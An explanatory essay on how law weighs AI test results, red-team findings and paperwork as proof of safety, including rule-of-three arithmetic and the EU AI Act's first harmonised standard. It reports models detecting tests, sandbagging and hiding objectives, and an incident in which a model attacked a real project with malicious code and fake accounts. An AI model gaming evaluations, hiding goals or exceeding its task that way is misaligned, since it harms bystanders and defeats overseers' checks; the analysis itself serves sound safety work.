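# How law can keep test results and paperwork from counting as proof that AI is safe

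## Safety claims, evidence and legal presumptions

AI laws increasingly require developers to show that their systems are safe. Developers respond by testing their models before release, hiring specialists to attack them and documenting how they manage risk. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) count seventeen such laws, guidelines and other instruments that at least thirteen jurisdictions adopted or strengthened between 2019 and early 2026.

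Test results and paperwork are useful evidence, but little of it concerns safety directly. Regulators often want to settle a high-consequence safety claim, meaning a claim that a system will not cause, or help to cause, a catastrophe. They receive a test score or a file of procedures. Both are proxy evidence, meaning evidence about something easier to observe than safety. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and machinery have worked with proxies for decades, and the law has rules for deciding how much weight a proxy gets. If applied carelessly, those rules can make a test result count as legal proof of something nobody has observed.

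### Process, behaviour and safety

A regulator may want to know whether a developer followed a process, how a system behaved in tests, or whether the system is safe in use. These questions can have different answers. A company can complete every step of its risk procedure and still release a dangerous model, or be careless and release a harmless one. A model can also behave well in tests and badly afterwards, because users try things that the testers did not or because the model can detect when it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers used blackmail when their goals conflicted with their situation, and others in which models distinguished test settings from deployment.

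Documentation is evidence of process. A risk committee's minutes, for example, show when the committee met, which hazards it discussed and who signed the decision, but they contain no observations of the model.

A behavioural evaluation assesses a model only by its outputs. If a tester sends a model 1,000 requests for help with growing a dangerous pathogen and counts 990 refusals, the tester has observed only how the model answered those requests. Red-teamers look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail or do harm. If a red team spends two weeks trying to talk the same model out of its refusals and succeeds with four prompts, it has found four weaknesses. The team's failed attacks reflect its own skill and patience as well as the model's strength.

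Behavioural tests can also fail to measure what they are meant to. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports a systematic study by Ren and colleagues (2024) of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The study found that many benchmarks built to assess harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general capability.

Paperwork is still useful. The same work distinguishes process regulation, such as nutrition labels, from substantive regulation, such as bans on ingredients. It argues that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to hurry with rules that reveal information. That is a good case for requiring developers to document and disclose information, because regulators can learn from it. It is not a reason to treat a complete file as a sign that a model is safe.

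### What tests can settle

Tests are well suited to proving that a capability is present, because one success is enough. De Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism* (2026) reports, for example, that Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for online safety, told the House of Lords in March 2026 about tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate. In those tests, eight out of ten chatbots were willing to help would-be attackers in the United States, for instance with tactical advice or possible sites.

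Tests can also bound an error rate, provided the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use. If a model misreads 20 of 10,000 representative invoices, its owner can fairly claim an error rate below 0.5%. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence as sufficient for both sorts of claim, and for bounds on bias and robustness.

Claims about rare failures are harder to prove. A null result, meaning a test in which no harmful behaviour appeared, can show that a failure is rare only as far as the number and variety of trials allow. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before its tenth, in 1986, when it exploded.

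Running more trials does not solve the other difficulty, which concerns absence claims. These are claims that a system lacks some property, such as a hidden objective, that it could have while appearing not to. Seth and Sankarapu's central argument is that a model that hides an objective during evaluation produces the same behavioural record as a model that never had one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* explains how the likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. The ratio compares how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the culprit's blood type matches the suspect's, and half of the possible suspects share that type. The match is certain if the suspect is guilty and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise, so the ratio is 2:1. If only a quarter share the type, the ratio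 is 4:1. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1:1 and is irrelevant.

The reasoning about the blood match also applies to a clean test record. In this example, an inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and any model without one is sure to pass. If a model with a hidden objective would fail the tests nine times in ten, a pass lowers the inspector's estimate to about 1 percent. If it would pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9 percent. The test record is the same in both cases, but the right estimate depends on how well the model could hide its objective, which the test did not measure.

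The argument applies fully only to a model that conceals its objectives perfectly. Imperfect concealment leaves traces, and better tests find more of them. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators could routinely detect hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone. They also discuss the objection that aviation and medical-device regulators already act on probabilistic bounds from tests. They reply that physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or an implant can fail, and that nobody has yet established comparable limits for advanced AI. Evidence from inside a model may help. In one experiment they cite, researchers who read a model's internal activations caught 95 to 99 percent of its deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. But that work needed access that independent verifiers do not have under current rules, and Seth and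 Sankarapu consider such methods too immature to solve the problem alone.

### Proof without certainty

Proving something in law means meeting a standard of proof, and no standard requires certainty. In most civil cases the standard is the balance of probabilities, which many scholars read as a probability above 0.5. Criminal guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. Courts refuse to put a number on this standard, though writers often assume 0.9 or 0.95 for the sake of discussion.

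The legal scholar Kaplan proposed in 1968 that the threshold of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Let A be the harm of acquitting a guilty person and C the harm of convicting an innocent one. A court should then convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + A/C). This threshold is 0.5 when the two errors are equally bad and about 0.91 when a wrongful conviction is ten times worse. The same formula applies to a regulator deciding whether to clear a product. If clearing a dangerous product does 99 times the harm of holding back a safe one, the regulator should require a 99 percent probability of safety, and a larger ratio would raise that threshold but never to 100 percent.

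Real courts do not recompute the threshold for each case, and once they make a finding they disregard any remaining doubt. In the English family case *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann described the law as a binary system "in which the only values are 0 and 1". He continued, in a passage that Malay Mail (2025) reprints, that if the party with the burden of proof fails to discharge it, the court treats the fact as not having happened. A judge who thinks a fact is 51 percent likely therefore treats it as true for the rest of the case.

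The UK Supreme Court held in *In re S-B (Children)* (2009) that past facts must be proved on the balance of probabilities, but that a court may act on a future harm if it is likely enough to justify prevention. How likely it must be depends on how grave the harm is. A small chance that a child will be killed can justify immediate action when the same chance that the child will miss school would not.

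The claim that an AI model is safe is a prediction about future harm, and it has to be judged by degree. If a statute instead makes the decision depend on whether the developer ran the tests, the decision becomes a yes-or-no finding about a past event.

Safety regulators work without certainty too. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a rule from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but nobody knew how much harm it did at 10 parts per million. Industry pointed to studies that had found no excess risk below that level. OSHA refused to accept those results as proof of a safe threshold, and assumed that any exposure carried some risk unless industry proved otherwise.

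The Court struck the rule down. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that OSHA first had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. As a rough guide, he wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour. OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could err on the side of overprotection where reputable scientists supported its assumptions.

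In American food law, eCFR's *§ 170.3 Definitions* likewise states that nobody can establish the absolute harmlessness of any substance in the present state of science. It defines a substance as safe if competent scientists are reasonably certain that it is not harmful under the conditions of its intended use.

### Burdens, presumptions and safe harbours

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It decided the benzene case, because neither side could show what low exposures did, and the plurality held that OSHA had to carry the burden. In some other laws on toxic chemicals, Congress had placed the burden on the party defending the substance. The choice matters at least as much when the claim is that an AI model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. If a regulator must prove that one exists, the developer can release the model after clean test results,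 but the same results may not be enough if the developer must prove that there is none.

FindLaw's *Presumption* defines a presumption as an inference the law requires from a known fact to one that is not known for certain. A rebuttable presumption holds unless someone proves otherwise. A conclusive presumption cannot be rebutted, and the evidence treatise *§ 5.02 Definitions of Presumptions and Inferences* argues that it is really a substantive rule. Its example is the common-law rule that a child under seven cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would lose even if they could show that a particular six-year-old fully understood what they were doing.

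Courts in England and Wales presume that computers work correctly, but the presumption is rebuttable. If the other side can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the party relying on it must prove that it was working properly. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes how this rule came about. A 1984 statute required anyone relying on a computer's records to show first that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing that requirement in 1997, and the presumption has applied since 2000. During the Post Office scandal, courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, on false evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon.

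It is unclear how much the presumption itself contributed. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says there is no known sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. A UK Government press release blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which kept the defendants from challenging Horizon effectively. The two explanations are compatible, because defendants who cannot see the bug reports have little chance of rebutting the presumption. Reform has been slow. In March 2026, Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords he had the impression that the minister preferred to deal with the problem through court rules rather than legislation (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

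A safe harbour protects a party from liability if it has taken specified steps, but does not establish any facts. This kind of protection was one issue in the Lords debate on chatbots. Kidron's amendment, which peers passed by 203 votes to 148, would make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism, and also to supply one without assessing and mitigating that risk. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, objected that the new offences would "treat risk assessment and mitigation as a defence", de Wolfe reports. A supplier charged over what its chatbot did could then cite its risk assessment in its defence.

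An AI system can comply with the law and still be unsafe, and legislators can let regulators act when this happens. Article 82 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's website, does this for high-risk AI systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring. If a national authority finds that such a system meets every requirement but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must make the operator remove the risk, and the operator cannot use compliance as a defence.

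### Four ways to turn a proxy into proof

Legislators can give a proxy for safety, such as a test result, the force of proof by defining safety as the proxy, creating a presumption, offering a safe harbour, or staying silent about what the evidence shows. In practice, these approaches differ in what happens when someone presents evidence that the model is dangerous. The clauses in italics are invented examples.

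A statutory definition can make contrary evidence irrelevant to whether a model is legally safe. An Act might say that a model is safe for its purposes if it has passed the evaluations listed in Schedule 1. If an engineer later leaked proof that a model which had passed sabotages its users' work, the model would still be safe in law, and the regulator would need some other power to act. A conclusive presumption would have the same effect.

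Under a rebuttable presumption, an engineer's proof that a model is unsafe counts, but someone has to obtain it and present it. Such a rule might read: *A model shall be presumed safe, unless the contrary is proved, if an independent red team has reported no critical weakness.* This can be a sensible way to save effort when the red team's report is strong evidence and outsiders can check it. Both conditions may fail when the report claims that something is absent, as this one does. The report may barely change the probability that the model is safe, and the developer holds the logs and model weights that could contradict it, much as the Post Office held the records about Horizon.

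Under a safe harbour, a court may never have to decide whether a model was safe. A statute might say, for example, that a developer is not liable for harm from a model if the developer adopted and followed a documented risk-management framework. Such a clause can reasonably be defended because it gives companies a reason to adopt good procedures and spares them liability for dangers nobody could have foreseen. But it also leaves victims of a dangerous model without a remedy whenever the paperwork was in order, and people can easily mistake a court's finding of no liability for a finding that the model was safe.

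Silence is the least visible of the four. A law might say, *"Before releasing a model, the developer shall test it for catastrophic risks and send the results to the Authority."* That sentence doesn't specify how good the tests must be, which result would bar release, or what anyone may conclude from a pass. Officials, judges and customers have to decide for themselves, and they can easily assume that the Authority has cleared any model whose results are on file. Seth and Sankarapu, who want legislators to spell out what such evidence can establish, find a real example in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The article requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, but it sets no threshold for a correct interpretation and no method of checking one. A developer could satisfy a permissive reading of the article with a saliency map, which highlights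 the parts of an input that seem to have influenced the output, without giving anyone grounds to believe that the interpretation is right.

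## What a red-team test that finds nothing can show

Suppose a developer sends a model 520 harmful requests and gets no harmful answers. If the law requires the test but doesn't state what passing it proves, an official has to work that out. Much of that work is arithmetic, which gives a definite answer as long as the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

The number is realistic, since AdvBench, one of the most widely cited public sets of adversarial prompts, contains 520. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses it to calculate which safety claims a clean result supports.

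### The rule of three

The model's true harm rate, p, is the share of such requests that it would answer harmfully. The probability that it responds safely to one request is 1 − p. If the requests are independent, the probability that it responds safely to all 520 is (1 − p)^520.

A high harm rate would make 520 safe answers in a row very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The cut-off is the value of p that solves

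(1 − p)^520 = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or about 0.57 percent. This is the 95 percent upper bound. The developer can report, with 95 percent confidence, that the harm rate on requests like these is at most about 1 in 174.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 520 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3, so 520p is about 3. For n requests, the bound is about 3/n, which here is 0.58 percent, almost the exact figure. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who published it in 1983.

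The bound is more reassuring for some harms than for others. If users send the model a million such requests, a rate just under 0.57 percent still means more than 5,000 harmful answers. A company could accept that many rude jokes, but not that many usable recipes for a pathogen. The chance that the true rate lies below the bound also depends on what else the official knows about the model, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent.

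### Common harms and rare ones

The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known harm rate would pass. At a rate of 1 in 100 requests, the chance of 520 clean answers is 0.5 percent. At 1 in 1,000, it is 59.4 percent, so the model will probably pass. At 1 in 10,000, it is 94.9 percent.

A developer who wants less than a 5 percent chance of a false pass needs 2,995 prompts if the harm rate is 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 if it is 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold drop in the harm rate requires about ten times as many prompts. The same calculation applies to certifying aircraft software, where the targets are far stricter.

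Kaur expresses the strength of a clean result as a likelihood ratio, the measure that the blood-type example illustrated. The calculation compares a worse model, with harm rate p, and a better one with half that rate. (Kaur chose half because a 50 percent reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim.) For 520 clean answers the ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^520

The further this ratio falls below 1, the stronger the evidence for the better model. If the worse model's rate is 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.07, and an official who began by giving each model a 50 percent probability should now give the worse one about 7 percent. If the worse rate is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44 percent. At 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 0.97 and the probability falls only to 49 percent.

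If 1 in 100 answers is harmful, a tester should expect about five harmful answers in 520, so finding none would be surprising. Finding none is the expected result if the rate is 1 in 10,000.

Kaur concludes from this that, for common harms, a test with no failures is stronger evidence than a test with one. If a model's harm rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, even one harmful answer in 520 points to the lower rate, because the higher rate should have produced about five. For harms rarer than about 1 in 750, one failure is stronger evidence than none. These comparisons concern how often a model does harm. If the question is whether it can do a particular harm at all, one reproducible failure nearly settles it, while finding no failures is almost worthless as evidence when the harm is rare.

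Kaur's "claims ladder" uses these calculations to list in a table the claims a developer may make. Each entry below is the number of independent prompts that must all pass.

| Claim | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate has a 95 percent upper bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
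| A model this harmful would pass less than 5 percent of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

With 520 prompts, a developer can make every claim but the last about a harm with a rate of 1 in 100. For the rarer harms, the developer can report only the upper bound. Even the largest of the eight public test sets Kaur reviewed, with 2,100 prompts, doesn't help much. Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a practical maximum. With that many, no clean result can even halve the odds that the model is the worse one if the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur argues that regulators should ask for other kinds of evidence about any catastrophic harm that rare, but doesn't claim that any particular one is, since nobody has good measurements.

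How much evidence a regulator should require depends on how bad each error would be, much as in Kaplan's formula for criminal trials. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and that the regulator starts with even odds that the model is safe. A clean result then has to shift those odds by a factor of 100, which takes 9,204 prompts if an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1 in 1,000.

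### Prompts that resemble each other, and users who don't resemble the testers

Real test sets rarely contain 520 independent prompts. Their writers tend to paraphrase a modest number of templates into families of similar prompts, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of roughly 2 percent, more than three times the original figure. Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends statistical models built for clustered data.

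Repeated sampling causes similar confusion. In the model card for Claude 2, one of its early models, Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2 percent. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not report how many of those were harmful. Users would care about that number because they receive individual responses.

More seriously, the test can leave out the requests that matter. A model might refuse every harmful request in English but comply with the same requests in another language, and an English test of any length would find no failures. Kaur cites published attacks that work by translating a request, encoding it, putting it in the past tense or wrapping it in role-play. Without some reason to think the test resembles real use, a clean result sets no upper limit on the harm rate outside the test.

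Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it seems, because most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it, so a good set of attacks should differ from ordinary queries. A comparison with real attackers' requests would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

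### Why a skilled red team needs a positive control

A good red-teamer reads each refusal, changes their approach and tries again, which may uncover failures that 100,000 stock prompts would miss. If an expert sends 100 messages, each building on the last, the whole campaign is one trial. Counting it as 100 independent tests makes the result look much stronger than it is.

To interpret a failed campaign, an official needs to know how often the same campaign would succeed against a dangerous model and how often it would seem to succeed against an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustration, a red team breaks dangerous models 90 percent of the time and acceptable ones 10 percent of the time. It therefore fails against dangerous models 10 percent of the time and acceptable ones 90 percent of the time, so one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 1/9. A fixed test to distinguish a harm rate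 of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to give the same ratio.

If a red team breaks 90 percent of unacceptable models but also "breaks" 85 percent of acceptable ones, perhaps because it counts textbook chemistry as a success, it will fail against 10 percent of the unacceptable models and 15 percent of the acceptable ones. The ratio is 2/3, so one failed campaign lowers the odds that a model is unacceptable by only a third. A red team that advertises its 90 percent success rate therefore also needs to report how often it "breaks" acceptable models.

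A developer can measure the first rate with a positive control, a model it knows to have the dangerous capability. If the red team can't elicit the capability from that model, its failure to elicit it from the new one is very little evidence that the new one is safe. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how well their red teams do against them. The second rate is harder to measure because somebody has to establish that the comparison model is acceptable.

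Under Kaur's reporting template, developers would supply these numbers for each category of harm. A developer would state the threat, how the testers tried to elicit harm, what counts as one trial, the number of trials and of harmful results, and how strongly the results are correlated. It would also give the upper bound, the red team's success rates against dangerous and acceptable models, the resulting likelihood ratio, and the highest claim on the ladder that the test supports. Other entries cover how closely the prompts match real use and how the model handles unfamiliar attacks. If the harm is probably too rare for any feasible test, the developer has to say so and name the other evidence it relies on. A legislator could make some of these entries compulsory.

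Developers already have most of this information when they finish a test, but they publish little of it. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine documents reported how correlated the trials were.

### Models that recognise a test

So far we have assumed that the harm rate depends only on the model and the requests. But a model that can tell when it is being tested may have a different harm rate in tests than in use, and then a larger test may not give a better estimate of the rate in use.

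Suppose that a model would answer 1 request in 100 harmfully, but has a 90 percent chance of noticing a test and behaves perfectly when it does. If it judges each prompt separately, it gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, and a tester with a few thousand prompts will probably catch it. If it judges the test as a whole, it has at least a 90 percent chance of answering every prompt safely, whether there are 520 prompts or 5 million. A clean result is then at least 0.9 times as likely from this model as from one that never does harm, so the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.9. Kaur argues more generally that when a model's answers all depend on one decision about whether it is in a test, that decision limits how much the answers can reveal.

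A positive control doesn't fully solve this, because the red team's success rate against a reference model that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested will overstate its chances of finding problems in a model that behaves better under test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, encountered a version of the problem during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was meant to attack a simulated network but targeted a real software project on the internet. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reported that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

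In October the institute published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and ran eight models through them. Each model began with notes on earlier attempts that had failed, so it had some reason to look for another way in. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. For three other Claude models, the rate was 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

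Anthropic appears to have made rapid progress, but its newer Claude models were also far more likely than Mythos 5 to write in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The newer models were also better than Mythos 5 at identifying the purpose of the exercise when asked afterwards.

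Anthropic's newer models may attack less often because they are better behaved, or because they are better at spotting tests and hold back when they spot one. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the fall in attacks to better alignment. Nor does the fall show that the newer models are dangerous and hiding it, since a model can suspect a test and still have no inclination to attack anyone. To separate the explanations, someone would have to observe the newer models when they do not suspect a test, or remove that suspicion and see whether the attacks return.

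GPT-5.5 also never delivered malicious code in the study, but when it held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. So although both models scored zero, GPT-5.5 might behave quite differently where an attack is easier. Even without this concern, zero attacks in 100 scenarios gives an upper bound of about 3 percent on the attack rate, if repeated runs of one scenario count as a single trial.

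The attacks that did occur are firmer evidence, but a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no victim. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 percent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. This explanation is weaker for Mythos 5, which had already attacked a real project.

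Järviniemi and colleagues also recreated the moment just before that attack and edited the model's notes to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. A questionnaire about the model's intentions would have made it look much safer than its conduct did. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

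In another evaluation, AISI found that two Claude models refused to help with safety research much less often than their predecessors. It said this was not enough to conclude that models would never undermine such research in real conditions, because the models might have recognised that they were being tested and AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

### Evidence from inside the model

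Reading a model's written reasoning helped AISI a great deal, but the model produces that text, and nobody can yet verify that it is complete or honest. Researchers have therefore tried to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an early trial as a game. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal that objective, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Seth and Sankarapu note that the teams with tools for studying the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. That is encouraging, but the winners' advantage may have come partly from access to the data.

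Another method is the linear probe, a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the model's activations. The experiment that caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1 percent of honest ones, used such probes. If those rates held in practice, a deceptive response would be at least about 20 times less likely than an honest one to pass without an alarm. One response without an alarm would then be far stronger evidence against deception than 520 clean answers are against a rare harm.

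An alarm would be harder to interpret. Suppose 100 out of a million responses are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of them, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 would be correct. Researchers measured these rates on deception they already knew about, so the rates may not hold for a new model that deceives in a different way.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested probes against people trying to defeat them. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during evaluation. One team prepared five models, training two to underperform and giving the other three odd habits, such as using many double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly identifying all three honest models as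 sandbaggers.

The probes had correctly signalled deception in one of the sandbaggers, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the investigators couldn't tell which signals to trust. In a second round, the investigators could also train the models, and they got two of the five right. Training a model on a single correct answer from the evaluation worked best. It restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training to remove sandbagging. The game was small, with one team of investigators, and its sandbaggers may have been easier to restore to full performance than a model with its own motive to sandbag.

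In a larger comparison, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each examination by making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

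With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58 percent. It had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models and hurt results on others. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse on average with these tools than with conversation alone. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3 percent, partly because the models started admitting to faults they didn't have.

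Internal evidence did help in some cases. In one, the researchers had used documents to plant a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in the model, and had used the weaker training against confession. The investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, in 8 with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics, and in 14 with one that describes them in words. It found it in 15 with each of two tools that used only outputs. No internal tool helped with a model that gave uncritical praise to Anthropic's researchers and nobody else.

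The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might use the same tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a behaviour planted by brief extra training may leave clearer traces than one that develops over a model's whole training, so real cases could be harder. Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, so the results don't show how often an audit would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. For the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22 percent. An auditor who finds nothing in such a model has learned very little, and nobody knows whether a frontier model with a real hidden objective would be easier or harder to audit.

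## The EU AI Act's first harmonised standard

The tests and audits described so far examine models. The first technical standard to gain legal force under the EU's AI Act concerns the companies that make them. EN 18286:2026 contains requirements for a quality management system, meaning the policies, procedures and records with which a company controls its own work. Since 14 October 2026, a provider that follows it has had the benefit of a legal presumption that it meets Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system from every provider of high-risk AI. (A provider is a company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name.)

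EN 18286 is a harmonised standard, the kind that private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that anyone who follows it meets the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The EU has regulated products this way since 1985, with legislators setting broad requirements and leaving the technical detail to the standards bodies.

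The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption can be rebutted, but public authorities bear the burden of proof. Companies may ignore a harmonised standard, but then they must show in some other way that they comply.

### From request to citation

The Commission starts the process by deciding which legal requirements it wants standards to cover. It sent its first request on AI to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, and replaced it with an amended request in 2025. The subjects include risk management, quality management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small companies and civil society.

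A joint committee called JTC 21, which the two bodies set up in 2021, then writes the drafts. Experts join it through their national standards bodies and work by consensus. A representative of Small Business Standards, an association for smaller firms, leads the working group on quality management. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered as observers. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not draft or vote.

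The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, but rejected it as a harmonised standard for the Act, although adopting it would have saved JTC 21 some work. The standard's concept of risk and overall objective differed from the Act's. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. ISO's management standards generally define it as the effect of uncertainty, which can include threats to a company's own goals, so a company could manage risk very well under ISO's definition and still endanger the public.

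Progress was slow. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures to speed up the work, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. The package also allowed a standard to go straight to publication after a successful first vote. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. As a result of these changes, fewer people can object late in the process, when a draft is complete enough for its weaknesses to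 show.

EN 18286 went through the usual public enquiry and formal vote. CEN opened the enquiry on the draft in late 2025, and anyone could comment through a national standards body. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, 17 partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, could comment too. The national bodies then held a formal vote on whether to accept the final text, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July. The votes show that the national bodies accepted the text, but the Commission is responsible for checking it against the Act.

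For AI standards, the Commission does that check with its own staff, mainly from its AI Office, instead of hiring outside consultants. They use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be consistent with EU law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests that demonstrate compliance objectively. Its requirements should also concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

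That last criterion is hard to apply to a quality management standard, which consists largely of requirements for the company. The draft of EN 18286 has whole clauses on resources and competence. JTC 21 could hardly have avoided this, because Article 17 itself regulates how a provider is organised, but a checklist designed for products fits such a standard poorly. An auditor can check reproducibly that a company has a test procedure, but it is much harder to check reproducibly that the procedure is good.

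The Commission says its review also checks whether a standard guarantees the level of protection the law requires. In practice, officials compare the clauses of a standard with the articles of an Act. Nobody has to collect evidence that companies following the standard build safer systems.

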